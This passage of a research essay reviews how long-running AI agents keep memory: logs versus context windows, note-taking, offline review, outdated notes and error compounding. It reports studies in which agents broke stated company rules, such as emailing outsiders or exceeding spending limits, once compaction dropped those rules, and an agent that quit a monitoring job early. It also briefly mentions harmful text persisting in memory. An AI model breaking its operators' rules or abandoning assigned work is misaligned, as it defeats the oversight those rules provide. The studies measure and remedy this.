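The simulation calls a huge model each time it updates one cell of a tape, so simulating another neural network this way would be far too slow to be practical. Every step must also be correct, and at 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of 10,000 correct steps in a row is only 37%. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle and couldn't get it to handle "if … then … else" reliably, though later models are much better at following instructions.

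Universality also implies less practical ability than the word suggests. A table with 29 entries could replace the language model in the 2023 construction, but we would not expect that table to maintain a codebase. Schuurmans wrote the program, including exactly what to store and when to read it, whereas an agent with a month-long job has to work that out for itself. Since a month's history is finite, the proof also gives no reason to prefer an external store to a context window large enough to hold the whole history.

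## Does external memory beat a longer context in controlled tests?

External memory helps mainly when an agent's history doesn't fit in the context window. The agent then does much better with a complete log that it can search with code. When the history fits and the model handles long contexts well, giving the model the whole history tends to work about as well as a memory system. Elaborate memory systems have no consistent advantage over simple search.

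### A coding agent with and without a log

The clearest evidence for external memory comes from Fox and colleagues, who ran ordinary coding agents with and without a complete log. Agents without the log had a context of up to about 250,000 tokens and could save any notes or helper programs they liked. They already had a simple external memory, so the experiment measured what the complete log added to it.

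The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games with six to ten levels each, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has to work out the rules for itself. In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the agent's earlier path, and the agent needs these ghosts to hold switches open. Agents had 500 actions per game. If a person typically needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for that level is

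$$S = \min\big((h/a)^2,\ 1.15\big)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more.

The log raised the score by 18.0 points on average, and by 15.7 to 21.0 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Because the formula squares the ratio, some of this gain may come from solving the same levels in fewer actions. The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show the rules. In a maze game with two blocks that move together, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and 34.2% on average without it. Both versions did well in games where the puzzle is mostly clear from the board.

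The second test was NetHack, a dungeon game in which one attempt can take more than 10,000 actions and death is permanent. Each agent made five attempts in a row at the same dungeon, and the log carried over from one to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would go on to win. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, an open model, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

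The log helped only modestly on the first attempt, when there were no earlier ones to consult, so most of the NetHack gain came from remembering previous attempts. An agent that maintains a codebase for a month needs similar memory, although the codebase changes over that time, while this dungeon started out the same on every attempt.

### What produced the gain

Fox and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. These are GPT-5.5's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

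| Set-up | Without log | With log |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, saved files kept | 24.0% | 41.2% |
| All tools, saved files wiped after every call | 19.9% | 40.7% |
| Python and keyword search, no editing tools | – | 38.3% |
| Keyword search, no Python | – | 27.2% |
| Reading files only | – | 23.1% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with all the tools and no log. It needed code to use the log. Python added 11 points, though some of that may have come from analysing the current board, which has little to do with memory. Note-taking added almost nothing once the agent had the log. Wiping its files lowered its score by half a point, compared with four points for the agent that had only its own notes.

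The log also gave the agent extra information, because it recorded the board after every action, while the agent without a log saw the board only at the end of each batch of up to 20 actions. This probably explains little of the gain, since showing the baseline agent the intermediate boards raised its score by only three points. Agents with a log of just the last 25 actions did worse than agents with the complete log, so the older entries helped.

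Window size mattered much less with the log than without it. When Fox and colleagues cut GPT-5.5's window from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the score of the agent with the log went from 41.2% to 44.3%, a difference within the noise. The agent without the log got steadily worse as the window shrank. When Kimi K3's window was cut from a million tokens to 100,000, it lost more than five points without the log and at most 0.3 with it. So a larger window mainly helps agents that have no good record outside it. The smaller window hardly changed GPT-5.5's cost per game, because the agent processed about half as many input tokens but fewer of them came from the cache.

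These results favour external memory, but not elaborate memory systems. Software writes the log without calling a model, and the agent's instructions are about 30 lines long. WorldModeler, a harness made for these games, has about 600 lines of instructions and two subagents. With GPT-5.5 it scored 45.1%, about four points more than the log, and used 5.8 times as many price-weighted tokens. Another specialised harness, Schema, scored 84.4% with Fable 5 against 82.1% for the log, counting the better of two runs, and used 4.2 times as many. A third, Arcgentica, which has four subagents that share a database of hypotheses, scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, compared with 42.4% for the log.

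However, these harnesses differ from the log in more than memory, and Fox and colleagues didn't test general memory systems such as Mem0. They also couldn't compare the log with a context window that held everything, because some logs ran to more than 320,000 lines, or roughly 20 million characters, which is too long for any available window. Games also suit this method unusually well because a program can replay them exactly from the log, while logs of software work are messier.

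### Full history against a memory system

Other researchers have tested the same model with either its whole history in the context window or a memory system. Many use LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chats between a user and an assistant. The shortest chats are about 115,000 tokens long, which fits in many current windows.

The newest model in these comparisons is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), it answered 66.6% of the questions correctly with the full history and no memory system, and 59.4% with Mem0. With StateMem, the paper's own memory system, it reached 65.6%, one point below the full-history result.

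Weaker models benefit more from external memory. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four open models, which scored between 19.2% and 38.0% with the full history and between 41.6% and 57.6% when several methods were combined to select parts of it. The best selection method varied a lot between models. One model got its best score, 66.4%, with only the most recent part of the chat, while another scored 7.6% that way.

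*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 memory methods, all with DeepSeek-V3.2. On its version of LongMemEval, the model scored 32.3% alone and 52.0% with Mem0. But the test comes from a collection whose histories average about 285,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2 has a window of 128,000, so the history probably didn't fit. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a window of a million tokens, scored 83.0% without any memory system, far higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 scored with any of the memory methods.

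Answering questions about a chat is also a poor substitute for long work. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 701 tasks of about seven parts each, which the agent does in separate sessions. For example, the agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in the next. The table shows the *MemoryArena* results beside those from the question-answering tests.

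| Test | Model | Full history | Memory systems | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | 65.6% at best | – |
| LongMemEval, longer version | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.3% | 10.7–52.0% | 21.3–50.3% |
| Facts that later text revises | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.0% | 19.0–49.0% | 18.0–54.0% |
| MemoryArena, average | GPT-5-mini | 16% | 12–14% | 17–20% |
| MemoryArena, web research only | GPT-5-mini | 6% | 10–24% | 4–28% |

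On MemoryArena, agents with memory systems did slightly worse on average than agents given the full history, and agents with retrieval did slightly better. Memory helped most with web research, where the records ran to more than 120,000 tokens. In shopping, an agent with the full history completed 58% of the steps, compared with 27 to 50% for agents with memory systems. The MemoryArena paper suggests that memory systems scored lower because they return compressed or reordered fragments, which may be harder for a model to use than the original sequence, and because the models were never trained to use these systems.

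The differences in the average are small. Only 20 of the tasks are in physics, but physics counts for a fifth of the average, so a single physics task changes it by one point. The benchmark is also too hard for the models tested, none of which completed a single group travel plan. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with an eight-billion-parameter model, every type of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit, so the results can't be used to rank them.

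Wang and colleagues also varied the context window directly. Their agent used tools over many turns, and the software dropped the oldest history when the window filled. The third column shows averages calculated from their results for the individual methods.

| Window (tokens) | No memory system | Average of 15 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 28.5% | 32.6% | 43.0% |
| 32,000 | 35.5% | 38.6% | 49.5% |
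| 64,000 | 45.3% | 48.2% | 53.1% |
| 128,000 | 39.5% | 40.2% | 48.0% |

The average method added about four points with the smallest window and less than one with the largest, where six of the 15 methods did worse than no memory system. The best method added 14.5 points with the smallest window and 8.5 with the largest, but those gains exaggerate what a developer could expect because the method was picked after seeing the results. Two methods that compress the history did worse than the baseline even at 16,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues think this is because tool use depends on exact details, such as the arguments of an earlier call.

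Wang and colleagues proposed no memory system, which makes their modest results more credible than large ones reported by a system's designers. The comparison by He and colleagues did include two systems that members of their team had helped design, Mirix and ReasoningBank, but both scored lower on average than giving the model the full history. However, none of these comparisons includes a model that finds old passages as reliably as GPT-6 Astra. Such a model might need a memory system even less when the history fits in its context window.

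### Histories too long for any window

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems on histories of two sizes, about 25 million and 115 million tokens. The larger size is close to the 113 million tokens estimated earlier for a month of continuous work. The histories are records of agents working on customised websites, such as an online shop and an office help desk. The 451 questions are about page layouts, procedures and recurring problems, and an experienced colleague could answer them. Because the histories are so long, the memory system has to pick out the evidence and pass it to a separate model, which answers the questions.

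The best result again came from a coding agent searching plain files. Codex answered 69.3% of the questions correctly with no special preparation, and a version with a written procedure, an index of the records and some helper scripts reached 72.5%. The strongest standard retrieval system, which used similarity search over pieces of the records and notes about them, reached 48.5%. Codex's accuracy fell only from 69.9% on the shorter histories to 68.7% on the longer ones. But it took about three minutes per question, while the retrieval system took less than a second.

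The gap between files and retrieval is partly due to the models used. Codex ran on GPT-5.4-mini with a high reasoning setting, while the retrieval systems used a nine-billion-parameter model to manage their searches. With the same small model, a more complex retrieval system that kept separate stores for raw observations, events and notes reached 57.8%. Some added complexity therefore helped when a weak model did the searching.

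Recurring problems were the hardest category. On the longer histories, Codex led to correct answers for 52% of these questions. In a separate trial, Wu, Ji and colleagues gave Codex only the records that contained the answers. It then answered about 90% of all the questions correctly, but still only 52% of those about recurring problems. Finding the right record evidently wasn't the main difficulty with these. An agent could read the record of its failed timeout fix and still not draw the right lesson.

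An earlier benchmark, BEAM, covers lengths in between. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, generated 100 conversations of up to 10 million tokens and wrote 20 questions about each. Models with million-token windows did substantially worse as the conversations grew. A memory system that combined a search index, the latest messages and a running list of important facts improved on the strongest alternative by 3.5 to 12.69% on average, depending on the model. But Tavakoli and colleagues designed both the system and the test. The models they tested date from 2025, and the questions test what a model can recall or infer from a chat, not whether it can finish a job.

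### Two large gains from developers' own tests

*ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more elaborate recent designs. It stores memories as lists of numbers, which people can't read, in a tree with broad subtasks near the top and details further down. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, determines when to add or change a branch. It also converts the branch that best fits the current situation into extra input for the language model, whose weights stay fixed.

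With the open model Qwen3-8B, ActiveMem completed 95.6% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It completed 83.3% without the tree and 93.1% without the ability to merge and delete memories. The same model with ordinary reinforcement learning and no memory system completed 85.6%. The tree therefore matters a great deal within this design, but none of the ablations replaced ActiveMem with a plain log and a search tool.

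Most of ActiveMem's tests are also short. On school mathematics problems, which involve no long history, ActiveMem improved the score from 89.5% to 94.8%. That gain must come from something other than long-term memory, such as the extra training. The test meant to show how ActiveMem handles growing histories includes up to 16 factual questions at once, but its prompts peak at around 5,000 tokens even without ActiveMem. With 16 questions, ActiveMem answered 2.83 correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for a larger model without a memory system.

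The reported savings also contain a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues write that ActiveMem needed 27.1% of the larger model's peak tokens and 29.3% of its time, but those percentages match the results for MEM1, a rival system. ActiveMem's own results work out at about 30% and 31%. ActiveMem did better than other open agents on harder web searches with up to 100 tool calls, but the comparison included no version without the memory, so we can't tell how much the tree contributed.

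Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reported a larger gain. Combining the memory tool with the deletion of old tool results improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 39% over the baseline, while deletion alone improved it by 29%. So deletion accounted for about three quarters of the gain, and adding the memory tool improved performance by roughly 8% over deletion alone.

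Anthropic gives no absolute scores. If the baseline solved half the tasks, deletion would have raised that to 64.5% and the memory tool to 69.5%. In a related test of 100-turn web searches, agents without deletion failed because they ran out of context. Almost any way of freeing space would look good against such a baseline, and Anthropic was announcing features it sells. Its later experiments on memory, from November 2026, are more informative, but they mostly concern how well agents choose what to write down.

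### A log beside good documentation

A developer who writes as theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that searching past session transcripts brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks. The developer's team tested agents with and without this search over many months. If anything, the search may have made the agents worse.

The report doesn't give scores or the number of tasks, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But its finding goes against the developer's interest, because the company had built a product around the idea that transcripts were valuable.

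One important condition was that the agents already had documentation, detailed commit messages and descriptions of earlier code changes, and were instructed to read these before starting work. theahura thinks the agents had already recorded the valuable parts of each session, so searching the transcripts mostly turned up what they had chosen to leave out. Automatic attempts to learn from company records didn't do much better. Each week, agents reviewed code changes, messages and documents and proposed updates to the team's standing instructions, but people accepted fewer than 20% of the proposals.

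So the comparison was between two external records, and the carefully written one made the raw one unnecessary. An agent playing an unfamiliar game has no documentation, which may be why the complete log helped so much there. In the codebase example, if the agent committed both its change to the database timeout and the reversal with clear messages, the version history already shows why the fix failed, and a log adds little. If it reversed the change before committing anything, the transcript may be the only record of the failed attempt.

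## Can agents choose what to remember and keep it correct?

The agents in theahura's tests had little use for old transcripts because they had already written down what mattered. This works only if an agent records the right things, which it has to choose before it knows what it will need. The newest models make this choice fairly well with little guidance. Keeping the notes correct is harder, because a note can be wrong from the start or go out of date, and the agent may rely on it in any later session.

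Suppose the codebase agent did write down in week one that it shouldn't retry the longer database timeout. In week three, a colleague gives the build its own database connections. The note is now out of date, and raising the timeout may be the right fix for the login test. The agent is unlikely to find this out because it will follow the note.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for when such notes do more harm than good. If an outdated note enters the context with probability $\xi$ and the agent then follows it with probability $\eta$, the agent does worse with memory than without when

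$$\xi\,\eta > b,$$

where $b$ is the benefit it gets from the notes that are still correct. Removing bad notes from the store lowers $\xi$. Checking a note before acting on it lowers $\eta$.

### Learning from wrong answers

Anthropic published a study of agent memory in November 2026. One of its experiments uses Continual Learning Bench, in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each question, Claude receives the correct answer and can write to a memory folder. Every question starts a new session, so only the folder carries over.

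To improve, the model has to work out why an answer was wrong, test that explanation, and record a rule for later questions. According to 机器之心, Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed at explanations but left them untested in scattered files. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model to complete every step. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about pitfalls.

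PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives the average rewards.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Each model did the task with and without the folder, so the gain in each row comes from memory. The gain was smaller for the two newer models, which already did better without notes. The results don't show whether a model gains more because it writes better notes or because it makes better use of them. Anthropic could test this by having each model answer from another model's folder.

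### Four hundred files or ten

Anthropic also gave models a folder for notes while they played *Pokémon Red*, a game that takes many thousands of steps. By about step 10,000, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one of the game's eight badges. Claude Fable 5 had won four. It had ten files, nine of them in two folders and one, global.md, at the top level (机器之心; Lorica, 2026, *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*).

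Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, item and character it came across. These records went out of date as the game moved on, and the model spent more and more time looking through them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth main set of folders. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game.

Fable 5 recorded information that the game wouldn't show again. It left out the player's money and position, which are on the screen at every turn, and kept routes, plans and rules it had worked out. It also wrote its own rules for using the folder. But one of its game rules is based on little evidence. After seven balls had failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it. It then noted that it should change the timing whenever three or more balls fail in a row. Catching is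 partly luck, so the new timing may not have caused the catch.

The comparison doesn't show that a smaller store leads to better play, because the model changed along with the memory. Fable 5 is much stronger than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further even with no notes. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to give Fable 5 the 413 files or Sonnet 3.7 the ten. The same problem applies to Opus 5.5, which kept a small set of notes, revised them as it went and finished the game. The 17 steps without a move are better evidence against large stores, because one model spent them on its files instead of the game.

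### Telling a model what to record

In another experiment, Anthropic varied the instructions and kept the model the same. On the database questions, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both did clearly better with a memory folder, even when told only that they had one. Anthropic then tried more specific rules, one at a time. Both models lost most of the gain from memory when told to record only failures. One likely reason is that correct answers also contain facts about the database that the models can reuse on later questions.

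Sonnet 4.6, an older model, needed more direction. It read its notes before fewer than half of its answers. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its explanations for wrong answers, its score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5, the next version, read its notes first 90% of the time without being told to, so that part of the advice was redundant. Anthropic now gives its best models only brief guidance, which is to make a note when somebody asks or when something is clearly worth keeping.

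### Checking notes against the record

A model that chooses well what to record can still record it incorrectly. Offline review rereads past records between sessions and corrects or reorganises the notes. Anthropic calls this dreaming and launched it for its agents in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). In *The State of Agent Memory*, an essay sponsored by a memory software vendor, Bronsdon (2026) writes that OpenAI has shipped a version too.

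Anthropic's example comes from *Pokémon Red*, where the player has to cross Mount Moon from west to east through caves. A one-way drop near the entrance leads back to the earlier route. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it as east of the mountain, when it is to the west. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, and soon afterwards it fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west, which fitted the false note. Claude fell three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean City, on the other side of the mountain.

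Anthropic then ran an offline review of the same folder. Claude compared its notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went straight back to the mountain and reached Cerulean City. This is a single example, but both attempts started from the same folder, one with the review and one without it, so the result is easier to attribute to memory than Fable 5's four badges are.

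The review worked because the transcripts showed where the building was. If the harness had kept only summaries, the false location might have been the only one on record. This is a reason to keep a complete log like the one Fox and colleagues tested, even for an agent that normally reads only its notes.

Transcripts are less useful for finding outdated notes. The old transcript would support the note about the timeout, because the build did hang in week one. A reviewer would also have to read the later code change and realise that it affects the note. Sometimes the change isn't in the agent's records at all. Two weeks after Bronsdon gave an agent a persistent memory, the agent reported that a vendor approval was still pending, although Bronsdon had cleared it a week earlier. If Bronsdon did that outside the agent's sessions, the agent couldn't have discovered it by rereading its transcripts.

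### A wiki beside a search tool

Offline review can also produce new reference material. Anthropic had Claude write a wiki from about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had acquired. The wiki's linked pages bring together information on each subject. The files total 420 million tokens, nearly four times the length of the history estimated earlier for a month of continuous work. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and merged pages, and checked claims against the originals.

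Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and measured the share of scoring criteria that the answers met. With the wiki alone, the share rose from 13% after two building sessions to 48% after 128. Search alone reached 53%, and search with the wiki reached 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

A gain of eight points on 25 questions is about two questions, so some of it could be chance. Building the wiki also uses many tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used only 100,000 tokens, Claude would have to answer 640 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build. That is easily worthwhile for a company that asks such questions every day, but an agent that looks up its own history a few times a week may never reach that number.

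The wiki had a larger advantage in a test on company mergers. More than half of the 24 questions required information from several documents, and many required judgement or arithmetic. Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search. The wiki gave no clear benefit on another legal task, where a search could usually find each answer in a single document. In a third case, the wiki Claude wrote was longer than the ten documents it was based on (203 kilobytes versus 115).

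Facts can also get lost while agents build a wiki. In a simulated acquisition, several agents wrote the terms of a set of contracts into one shared table. They overwrote one another's entries, summarised badly and left terms out. A legal brief Claude wrote from this wiki included only 41 of the 57 facts it should have. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and build it again. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. Coverage improved, but the gain might be smaller on new contracts because Claude had revised the instructions after seeing its mistakes on this task.

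Software can prevent part of this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that several agents can use one store at the same time without overwriting each other. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a system in which every change creates a permanent version that people can inspect or restore. But neither feature would stop an agent from summarising a contract badly, and someone has to notice that a term is missing before restoring it.

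### When the facts change

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested outdated notes in a simulation. A simple program stands in for the agent. It chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks and learns whether the tool worked. The correct choice stays the same at first, then switches without warning. These are the success rates after the switch.

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every record (append-only) | 0.210 |
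| Replaces the old record at the next success | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Retires records that stop working | 0.950 |

The append-only program did worse than the one with no memory because it kept choosing the tool that used to work. Replacing old records didn't help. The program stored a new tool only after succeeding with it, and its old record kept it from trying a new one.

The method that did well, TEPA, counts how often each record has led to success ($s$) and failure ($f$), and estimates its reliability as

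$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}.$$

It retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 or if the success rate over recent attempts falls below 0.34. The second condition matters more for well-established records. A record with 40 successes would need 95 failures to meet the first condition, but only a few recent failures to meet the second. The store archives retired records, so they can return if the old tool starts working again.

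This result shows how memory can make an agent worse, but not how often that happens to language models, which might notice that a tool has stopped working and try another. Zhou and colleagues did test a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that later text revised. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, but simply keeping the latest value for each fact did equally well. In a small trial with a much longer text, append-only memory scored 35% and TEPA scored zero. TEPA also relies on recognising which records are about the same thing. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the labels it uses for this, its success rate in the simulation fell from 0.950 to 0.777.

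Counting failures wouldn't help with the note about the timeout, because nothing can contradict "don't retry" while the agent obeys it. The agent would do better to also record the reason for the note, which is that the build and the login test share database connections. A later session could then check whether they still do.

### Instructions that disappear in summaries

A correct note can also get lost. Du imagined an agent that forgets a rule about the production database after a few rounds of summaries. Chen (2026) tested similar cases in *Governance Decay*. In these tests, an agent receives a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and then works on other tasks. The harness compacts the history, and then a user asks for something that would break the rule.

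While the rule was in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of the trials. The violations depended on whether the summary still contained the rule. In a larger set of trials with compaction, the agents never broke rules that were still in the summary, but they broke 38% of those it had dropped. Chen also edited one model's summaries by hand. Removing the rule led to violations in 60% of the trials, and putting it back reduced that to zero.

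Compaction raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points, compared with 50 for company rules such as a spending limit. The models had learned the general norms in training, so following them didn't depend on the summary.

Chen's summaries were unusually short. In one test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15. Anthropic's default method allows much longer summaries, and the one in Isabella He's test had 2,783 tokens. A single compaction in a well-built harness is therefore probably less harmful than one would expect from the 30% figure. But a long-running agent compacts many times, and in Chen's trials the violation rate rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

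Several remedies worked. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions and which many harnesses don't compact. Keeping the oldest part of the conversation word for word also prevented violations, because that part contained the rule. Chen's own remedy is to store the rules separately and reinsert them after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens each time, and the agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. It works only for rules that somebody has stated, so an agent could still lose a preference that it had inferred from a user's corrections.

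*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, used in a ten-day run at Salesforce. Compaction reset the main agent's context 47 times, and each time the agent reread a file of standing decisions by the person in charge. When an agent that was supposed to watch a running job stopped before the job had finished, the researchers' system added a rule against this to every agent's instructions. After it happened again, the harness began blocking such agents from stopping early, so the rule no longer depended on an agent remembering it, and the problem did not recur. The run had no comparison without these measures, so it shows that they can work but not how much they contributed.

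Persistence has a risk of its own, since harmful text that an agent saves to memory can influence later sessions too.

### Do better models make memory rules unnecessary?

Agents increasingly decide for themselves what to write down. Two strong models lost most of what they had gained from memory when they were told to record only failures. Fixed rules for reading notes can be just as unhelpful. Lorica describes a test, Continual-ARC, in which an agent repeatedly saw the same kinds of puzzle and had already stored the right rule for each. Its software loaded six notes before the agent saw the puzzle, and they included the right rule only 40 of 154 times. A model that could search its notes after seeing the puzzle might well have found the right rule more often.

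The case is weaker for rules that protect information. Chen's results do suggest that a better summariser helps. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, the violation rate stayed between 7% and 13% whichever of three models acted on them, compared with 33% to 93% when DeepSeek's or Anthropic's model wrote them. But over the 810 compactions estimated earlier for three weeks of work, even a summariser that kept a rule 99.9% of the time would more likely than not lose it. Inserting the rule again after each compaction takes 47 tokens and removes the risk, so there is little reason to wait for a perfect summariser. The same goes for saving earlier versions of notes and keeping the transcripts.

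Nijkamp and colleagues go further and argue that an agent's ability to run without forgetting is a property of the harness rather than the model. That seems too strong, because Anthropic's newer models are much better at keeping notes than older ones, though they too are ordinary models without built-in memory.

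## Can planning and checking take the place of memory?

An agent with a perfect record of its work can still fail if it makes a mistake and then builds on it. Some researchers think accumulated errors end more long runs than forgetting does. If they are right, a long-running agent mainly needs a plan that splits the work into short pieces, and checks that catch errors before they spread. Each piece would fit easily into a context window, and memory would matter much less.

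### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing an $n$-step task is $p^n$. At 99.9% reliability per step, it would complete a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task less than 1% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

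$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% chance of success, the task horizon $H_s$ is 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change scores on a short test, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Horizons could therefore have grown quickly without larger windows or better memory.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

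$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this formula, success falls to 80% at $0.322\,T$, so the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Newer models fit less well. The table shows METR's figures as of May 2026, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. They include a March correction by METR that made the horizon for Opus 4.5 slightly shorter than in January.

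| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

Mythos Preview's time horizon exceeds 16 hours, the limit of what METR's suite can measure reliably. Among the other models, the longest 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the longest 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours. Those two figures belong to different models, but the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is also well above 3.1 for every individual model.

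Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepts a new analysis of METR's data in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The chance of success is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k},$$

where $k = 1$ gives the constant rate again. For AI agents $k$ is about 0.6, which implies a ratio of $3.1^{1/0.6}$, or about 6.6. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two formulas make these predictions:

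| Task length | Success, constant rate | Success, falling rate ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

METR estimates that Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, meaning it succeeds at 80% of tasks of that length. This is closer to what the falling rate predicts, but the confidence interval runs from 27 to 170 minutes. Predictions for very high reliability are much less certain. According to Ord, the new formula gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and the data aren't sufficient to determine which is right.

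We can't tell from the success curves whether agents fail through error or through forgetting. If they failed mostly by forgetting, the failure rate should rise as their history grew, so a falling rate seems to count against forgetting. But as Ord noted in 2025, mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the rate fall. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each group. Overall, its success falls to 80% at 44 minutes and to 50% at 4.9 hours, a ratio of 6.8. These figures are close to those for Opus 4.5, even though the agent in the example doesn't become more reliable as it works. METR's suite probably does mix tasks in this way, given how widely GPT-5's success varied among tasks of similar length.

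For people, $k$ is about 0.37, so their success rate declines even more slowly on long tasks. They may be better at correcting their mistakes, or METR's human data may combine people of different skill levels.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether agents stay equally reliable at every step, using a task that needs hardly any planning or knowledge. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, usually made a mistake within 15 turns.

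Accuracy on individual turns fell as well. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. After 100 turns of correct answers, models with more than 200 billion weights were still nearly perfect, so context length had little effect on them. When the history contained errors, they made more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict how a text will likely continue, since a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Unlike the effect of length, self-conditioning did not shrink in larger models.

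Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, so the model in this experiment did better with less memory. Asking it to verify its answers did not fully solve the problem. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect at all, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add up no more than six.

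Today's agents mostly reason before they act, so they may be safe from this simple form of self-conditioning. But adding numbers has little in common with maintaining software, and Froger and colleagues found a similar problem in newer agents, which reused their own faulty scripts in later tasks.

### A year with a vending machine

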